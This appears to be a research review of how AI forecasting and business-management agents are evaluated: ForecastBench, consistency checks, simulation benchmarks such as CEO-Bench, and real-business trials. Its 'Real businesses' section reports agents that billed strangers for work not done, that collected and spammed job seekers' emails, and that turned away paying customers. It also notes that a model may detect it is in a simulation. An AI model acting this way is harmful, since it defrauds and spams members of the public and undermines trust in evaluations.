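On market questions, Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. By August it led by 76.6 to 75.6 on the index. Before conversion to the index, its squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (0.002 to 0.035). These intervals overlap almost completely, so either side could be ahead. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

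Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison all date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the facts aren't in dispute. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions once, working largely alone and without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. The AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. The institute concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The results don't seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that another one-off round would become outdated in the same way, and would prefer a continuous contest in which forecasters can update.

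A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that comparing a single model with the median of a human crowd gives the people an unfair advantage, because the median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which uses a small group of models.

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by recruiting professional forecasters each season to answer the same questions as AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was down to 0.26 points this summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. These results are better evidence of near-parity than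 ForecastBench provides, although these questions are short-range too.

### Judgement or a copied price?

Good Judgment's other main objection concerns the prices. The institute had earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. A system that copies a price relies on the judgement of the people who set it. For most questions about the next twenty years, no market price exists, so a funder needs to know how well the system forecasts without one.

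Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged.

| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price that forecasters saw, ten days older | 70.9 |
| The institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

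The baseline models did little better than answering 50% to every question when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would have.

Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts statistically and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The test used the market price on the due date, which is newer and harder to match than the price in the instructions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better than the market only without the correction. Dominus considers it fair to leave out the correction for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning holds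 for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already leading on much of the same data.

None of this proves that any particular system copies market prices. An accurate forecaster will often agree with an accurate price, and half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that the due-date price is the appropriate standard for systems with tools. It also plans to retire its separate ranking of models that work without prices or tools, although the price-free scores are its closest test of forecasting where no market exists.

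### From weeks to decades

A dataset question on ForecastBench can have up to eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead. But Cassi's entry dates from 10 May 2026 and the institute announced likely parity on 16 July, so the entry's forecasts scored by then could have covered ten weeks at most. The superforecasters' scored forecasts could have covered two years at most. The institute's longer-range questions have not yet resolved.

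The institute once gave forecasts on unresolved market questions a provisional score by comparing them with the crowd's forecasts until the questions resolved (ForecastBench Team, 2025, slides). For a question about the distant future, such a score would measure agreement with people who don't know the answer either.

Forecasting over weeks often means recognising that little will change. Over decades, small errors in the expected rate of change become large errors in the forecast. Suppose a model expects a district's health budget to grow by 3% a year and it actually grows by 5%. After one year the budget is only 2% larger than the model expected. After twenty years it is 47% larger, and the district may have piped water instead of chlorine dispensers. A test on next year's budget would barely distinguish the two growth rates.

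Human forecasters have a moderately encouraging record over a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute later scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Over those roughly three years, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

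In the tournament, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups were equally accurate up to 2025, but that is no reason to prefer either number, and their accuracy may not last for eighty years. Even the outcome in 2100 would hardly help, because if humanity survives, the two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.0036 and 0.0001, both excellent. We would need something like a hundred reruns of the century to tell a 1% risk from a 6% risk by counting extinctions.

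Both groups also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. One wrong assumption about the speed of AI can make several forecasts wrong at once, so the 38 questions provide fewer than 38 independent tests. Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that this summer leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a handful of famous mathematics problems) this year. AI solved one in September. One surprise at 5% is unremarkable, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that forecasting habits that work well over weeks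 fail when a trend is accelerating.

### Looking for contradictions

Researchers can already use the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues to test whether a model's forecasts for 2046 contradict each other. Each contradiction offers a bettor a guaranteed profit. If a model gives a 60% probability to an event and 50% to its negation, a bettor who sells a $1 bet on each at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out $1, whatever happens.

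Paleka's team used ten checks, most of which involve several questions. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that most households in a district will use chlorine in 2030. It gives a 45% chance that child deaths will halve by 2046 if most households use chlorine in 2030, and a 20% chance if they don't. Its overall probability that deaths will halve should then be 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.30. If it answers 50% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. In 2030 we could also score the first forecast, but not the three about 2046.

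de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. That may be true of the best agents, but it wasn't true of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked it separately about events and their negations, and let it search the news. The typical (root mean square) gap between the sum of its two answers and 100% was about 22 percentage points, twice the gap in the bettor's example.

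Finding a contradiction is easier than knowing how to fix it. In an example by Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, since every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to make both 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves but the first, which was exactly right, gets worse. The mean squared error still falls, from 0.020 to 0.0125, but a decision may depend on the first forecast, which is now less accurate.

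Perfectly consistent forecasts can be badly wrong. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance that child deaths will halve and a 90% chance that they won't, while a second gives 60% and 50%. Only the first passes the check. If deaths do halve, the first model's Brier score on the two statements is 0.81, while the second's is (0.4² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.205. A third model that answered 90% and 10% would also have passed, with a score of 0.01. Because the first and third models both pass, the check doesn't help the funder decide which of them to believe.

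Yuan and colleagues found the same thing on real questions. When they had an untrained model reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, the contradictions disappeared but the Brier score got 4% worse. They had more success training a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasons for related forecasts and revise each forecast. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. Without the written reasons, the improvement in accuracy fell to 2.7%. Contradictions are therefore a useful sign that the model has used different evidence for two related questions. But the training rewarded accuracy as well as consistency, using questions that had already resolved, and the twenty-year question has no outcome to train on yet.

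### Training on questions that have resolved

There are many resolved questions about the recent past. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (December 2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used them to train OpenForecaster, a version of Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model. One model read about 248,000 news articles and wrote up to three questions from each, typically with a name or a place as the answer. A second model discarded unclear questions. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, so this model also removed hints. About 52,000 questions remained. Training without removing the hints made the forecasts worse.

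OpenForecaster gives a short answer and a probability, q, that the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 30% confidence, a correct answer scores 1.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09. The extra 1 for a correct answer encourages the model to guess even when it is unsure. Without it, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, compared with 4% under the full reward.

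On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, though some large models answered more questions correctly. All the models could read news up to a month before each question resolved, so this was largely a test of forecasting a month ahead. Accuracy still declined from May to August, which Chandak and colleagues expected, reasoning that events further in the future are harder to predict. But the news was just as recent for the later questions, so the decline may reflect the models' background knowledge being more out of date, or the questions being harder.

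To see whether the training helped with more distant events, the team ran Paleka's checks on questions that resolve as late as 2028. They summarised the results with two measures, one based on the profit a bettor could guarantee and the other on whether a contradiction is too large to be random variation in the model's answers.

| Check | Change in guaranteed profit | Change in second measure |
|---|---|---|
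| "A and B" against A and B separately | −75% | −42% |
| An event against something it implies | −67% | −39% |
| The same question in other words | −33% | −17% |
| "A or B" against A and B separately | −12% | +28% |
| An event against its negation | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | −15% | −4% |

Negative numbers are improvements. OpenForecaster improved on most of the checks but got worse at the simplest one, negation. The paper's main text reports larger overall improvements, 44% and 19%, and doesn't explain why they differ from these detailed results. Negation may have got worse because nearly all the training questions asked for a name or a place, and only about 2,000 asked for a yes or no.

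Paleka's team found that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, which is why Chandak and colleagues use consistency checks in place of the missing answers. That pattern comes from questions with known outcomes and may not hold for questions about 2028. It is also weaker evidence of better accuracy when a model has improved on some checks and got worse on others.

### Rerunning a simulated world

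Nobody can rerun history, so the institute has begun to test forecasts on simulations. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) pause a simulation, give a model a written report on the simulation's state, and ask what will happen next. They then continue the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event occurs in 300 of the runs, its probability is about 30%, and they can score a forecast against that probability instead of a single outcome that may be due to luck. They tested 24 models on a city-building game, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, and a simulated epidemic.

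Forecasts of quantities became less accurate further into the future. In the city game, the error beyond what chance made unavoidable rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. In the strategy game, it more than doubled between the nearest and the furthest date. The models also underestimated the chance of large increases. For each quantity, they gave a level that it should exceed at most a quarter of the time, but 150 turns ahead the quantities exceeded those levels 56% of the time. In forecasts of historical measles cases in US states, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks. We would expect this from forecasters who underestimate how growth accumulates.

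In the strategy game, no model beat a simple rule that added the average change in the other simulated games to the current value. The rule's error was 0.07 and the best model's was 0.40. The rule had a large advantage because it could use the later history of the other games and the models could not. For a real district in 2046, the closest equivalent to that history is the history of districts that developed earlier, and there may be few similar ones.

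Lee and colleagues ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so these results probably understate what the best models can do. The written reports also left out some of the simulation's state, but this missing information doesn't explain all the errors. In the epidemic without vaccination, standard equations applied to the same report gave better forecasts than 17 of the 24 models.

The simulations also help distinguish cause from correlation, which matters more for decisions than for forecasts. Districts that get chlorinators may have fewer child deaths in 2046 only because richer districts are more likely to get them, but a funder needs to know what the chlorinators would change. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. In a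 simulation, researchers can go back to the same moment, change one thing and compare the results.

When Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the strategy game's future, the models revised related forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time in cases where the fact made a clear difference. But they often revised them by the wrong amount, and on average their forecasts became no more accurate. Models that were better on general tests forecast an epidemic under a vaccination campaign more accurately. Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters on such simulated worlds, since they can supply as many scored long-range questions as needed. No one has yet tested whether skill learned there would carry over to the real world.

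## Long-range decisions in simulation: CEO-Bench

A funder with good forecasts still has to decide what to pay for, and its decisions are harder to score than its forecasts. Suppose it pays for chlorine dispensers instead of piped water, and child deaths in the district halve by 2046, as it forecast. That outcome is enough to score the forecast. To score the decision, we would also have to know how many children would have died with piped water, which nobody can observe.

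A good decision can also turn out badly. If one programme has an 80% chance of saving 100 lives and another is certain to save 60, a funder that wants to save the most lives on average should choose the first. There is a 20% chance that it will save nobody, and the choice will then look like a mistake. Luck averages out over many similar decisions, but few funders make many decisions whose results take twenty years to appear.

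Simulations like those Lee and colleagues used to test forecasts can also replay a decision. In one such simulation, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a language model runs a software company for 500 simulated days.

### What the agent controls and what it can't see

The company sells subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is its cash on day 500, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero. Each simulated week, the agent writes programs that call any of 34 tools. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, fund product development and customer support, add computing capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on a simulated social network. It can also search 19 tables of company records.

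The simulator contains 26 customer groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality they will accept at a given price. The agent never sees these limits, the customers' satisfaction or the competitors' plans, so it has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and support requests.

Most costs are immediate, but many effects arrive late. If the agent raises the price from $12 to $15, customers reconsider only when their monthly bill is due, so after a week less than a quarter have had to decide and most cancellations are still to come. Unhappy customers who leave also damage the company's reputation, which reduces later sign-ups. Product development takes time to show results too, and competitors catch up faster with general improvements than with improvements for one customer group. In the best run of Anthropic's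 Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million.

At the start of every simulated week, the software clears the agent's history and keeps only its instructions and a file of notes it has written. The agent can therefore follow a strategy for all 500 days only if it records the strategy well in that file.

### Sixteen models and a set of fixed rules

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. The table shows a selection from the revised results of July 2026.

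| Agent | Bankruptcies | Final cash, best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $0.07 million | 414 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt | 36 |
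| Fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.76 million | 500 |

The 16 models went bankrupt in 25 of their 48 runs, and only the first three in the table ever finished with more than $1 million. Three models, including Qwen 3.7 Max, survived every run but lost at least 63% of their starting cash. These results don't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its average is $3.8 million. Three runs are also too few to measure reliability, since a model that goes bankrupt half the time has a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three.

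All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events. The differences between a model's runs therefore come largely from its own choices, but the results are weak evidence of how it would do in another market. *YC-Bench*, a similar test in which agents run a simulated startup for a year, used three seeds for each of its 12 models.

The fixed rules beat every model by keeping prices constant and focusing on a single customer group. They set spending at $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. However, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules on the same seed and reported the best. The rules also relied on the simulator's own table, which the agents couldn't see, for the most effective advertising channel. The result shows that a simple strategy can do well in this market, but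 not that a manager could have found it in advance.

The comparison with the rule-based baseline also changed between versions of the paper. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports the June scores, in which Claude Fable 5 made $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the baseline, which scored $15.76 million in both versions. By July GPT-5.5's best result had fallen to about $33,000, and the revised paper doesn't explain why. The market probably didn't get harder overall, since the baseline's score stayed the same, unless the team didn't rerun it. Until the cause is known, it would be unwise to rely on small differences between models or on whether a model beats the baseline.

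### How the companies failed

Some agents became too cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending and waited, which preserved cash for a while but left the company with too little revenue. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the run. It also spent 88% of its development money on improvements for specific customer groups, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. In the first weeks, those two Claude models forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weaker models.

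These habits may not have caused the better results, because Chen and colleagues compared whole runs. A simulator would let them return to day 100, change only how the agent spends its development money, and compare the results. They did change some other conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better without competitors, and two leading models took fewer actions and did worse when run in standard coding software. The scores therefore depend on the surrounding software as well as the model.

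When the simulation lasted only 50 days, no model made a profit. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But investments have less time to pay off in 50 days, and the best 500-day run still had much less cash on day 30 than it started with.

The score also doesn't count anything after day 500. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left at the end of their best runs, and Sol had lost its last ones by day 420. Running a company down can make sense when only the final cash counts, but a real owner would be left with little beyond the bank balance. The simulator represents the product as a single quality number, so it can't test whether an agent would choose a good product to build.

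### Choosing the next step and planning ahead

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for why agents that reason well at each step do badly over long sequences. They argue that step-by-step reasoning tends to select the action that looks best now, whereas planning requires comparing where each action leads.

Suppose a district can fund one water project this year and another next year. This year's choice affects what the district can achieve next year.

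| This year's project | Benefit this year | Best possible benefit next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand out chlorine tablets | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Train pump mechanics | 2 | 50 | 52 |

An official who picks the best next step chooses the tablets, because they bring 10 points this year and the mechanics bring 2, and loses 32 points of benefit. If the mechanics would bring 5,000 points next year instead of 50, the official would still choose the tablets, because this year's figures would be the same, so the loss has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen with any rule that scores each step without considering what follows.

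Considering more options doesn't solve the problem. In beam search, an agent keeps several partial plans and drops those with the lowest scores so far. If the official keeps two plans and a radio campaign would bring 8 points this year, the official drops the plan with the mechanics before its benefit appears. However many plans the agent keeps, it will drop the best one in some situations.

The official would see the total of 52 by looking one year further ahead, but would have to look even further if the mechanics' benefit came only in the third year. The proofs show what can go wrong in the worst case, but they don't show how often it happens.

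The team had models answer questions by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director, then to the director's birthplace. Every network contained a path to the answer, but some first steps were traps that looked best at the time and led away from the answer.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
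| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

All the methods performed equally well when the team forced them to take a correct first step, and all failed when it forced them into a trap. Most of the difference between the methods therefore came from the first decision.

FLARE is the paper's proposed remedy. The agent simulates several possible sequences, usually three steps long, and a language model compares how they turn out. FLARE uses these comparisons to update the value of each possible first step. The agent then takes only the best first step and plans again from the new position. FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% on the set of questions with the lowest scores. In one of the two agent systems tested, Meta's small LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 73.9% with FLARE, while GPT-4o scored 68.6% choosing one step at a time.

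The results are weaker evidence that current models can't plan. On simulated household tasks, FLARE raised the success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. Developers now train most leading models in a similar way. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 looked ahead by writing a program to project its cash over the final weeks under several assumptions about cancellations.

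FLARE also depends on reasonable predictions of what each action will lead to. An agent in a network of facts can follow the links to see where they lead, but the district official has to forecast. If the official expects the mechanics to bring 5 points next year instead of 50, looking ahead gives a total of 7 and the official still chooses the tablets.

### Real businesses

Several groups have given agents real money to manage, which shows what a simulator may leave out. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model that came second in *CEO-Bench* ran an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and the balance fell from $350 to $250.50. One day is far too short to judge an investment, but the agent spent much of it looking for a way to reach customers. In *CEO-Bench*, it can buy advertising with a single command.

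Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a longer test in which each model had $300 and 72 hours. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. *CEO-Bench* leaves out legal compliance, so it can't show whether a profitable agent would behave like this.

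Newer models have also lost money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business began with $1,000.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

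GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent so little, and it turned away paying customers. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Claude Fable 5.2's funeral-programme business had the highest revenue of the 15, $338, and the largest loss, $503. Ranking by profit over three days favours caution, which did badly over 500 simulated days, so neither ranking predicts the other well.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated test in which an agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Chen and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents running real businesses had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. It attributes this to poor long-term planning and judgement, and a tendency to put pleasing customers ahead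 of profit. Those agents used older models, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance drops outside a simulation.

A more direct comparison would start a simulation from the current state of a real business. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Andon Labs has begun doing this with "digital clones". Researchers can replay a realistic decision many times this way. However, they still have to simulate how customers respond, and the model may detect that it is in a simulation.

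A single real company can't provide such a comparison. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and put an AI in charge of doubling its revenue. Even if revenue doubles, we won't know what a human manager would have achieved with the same company.

All of these tests put the agent in charge, but a funder or manager may only want advice. A manager can reject a bad suggestion, but can also be persuaded by it if it is well written. A randomised trial like the one Ought proposed for Elicit could measure the overall effect of such advice. It would need about 1,570 managers with access to a model and 1,570 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD improvement in profits.
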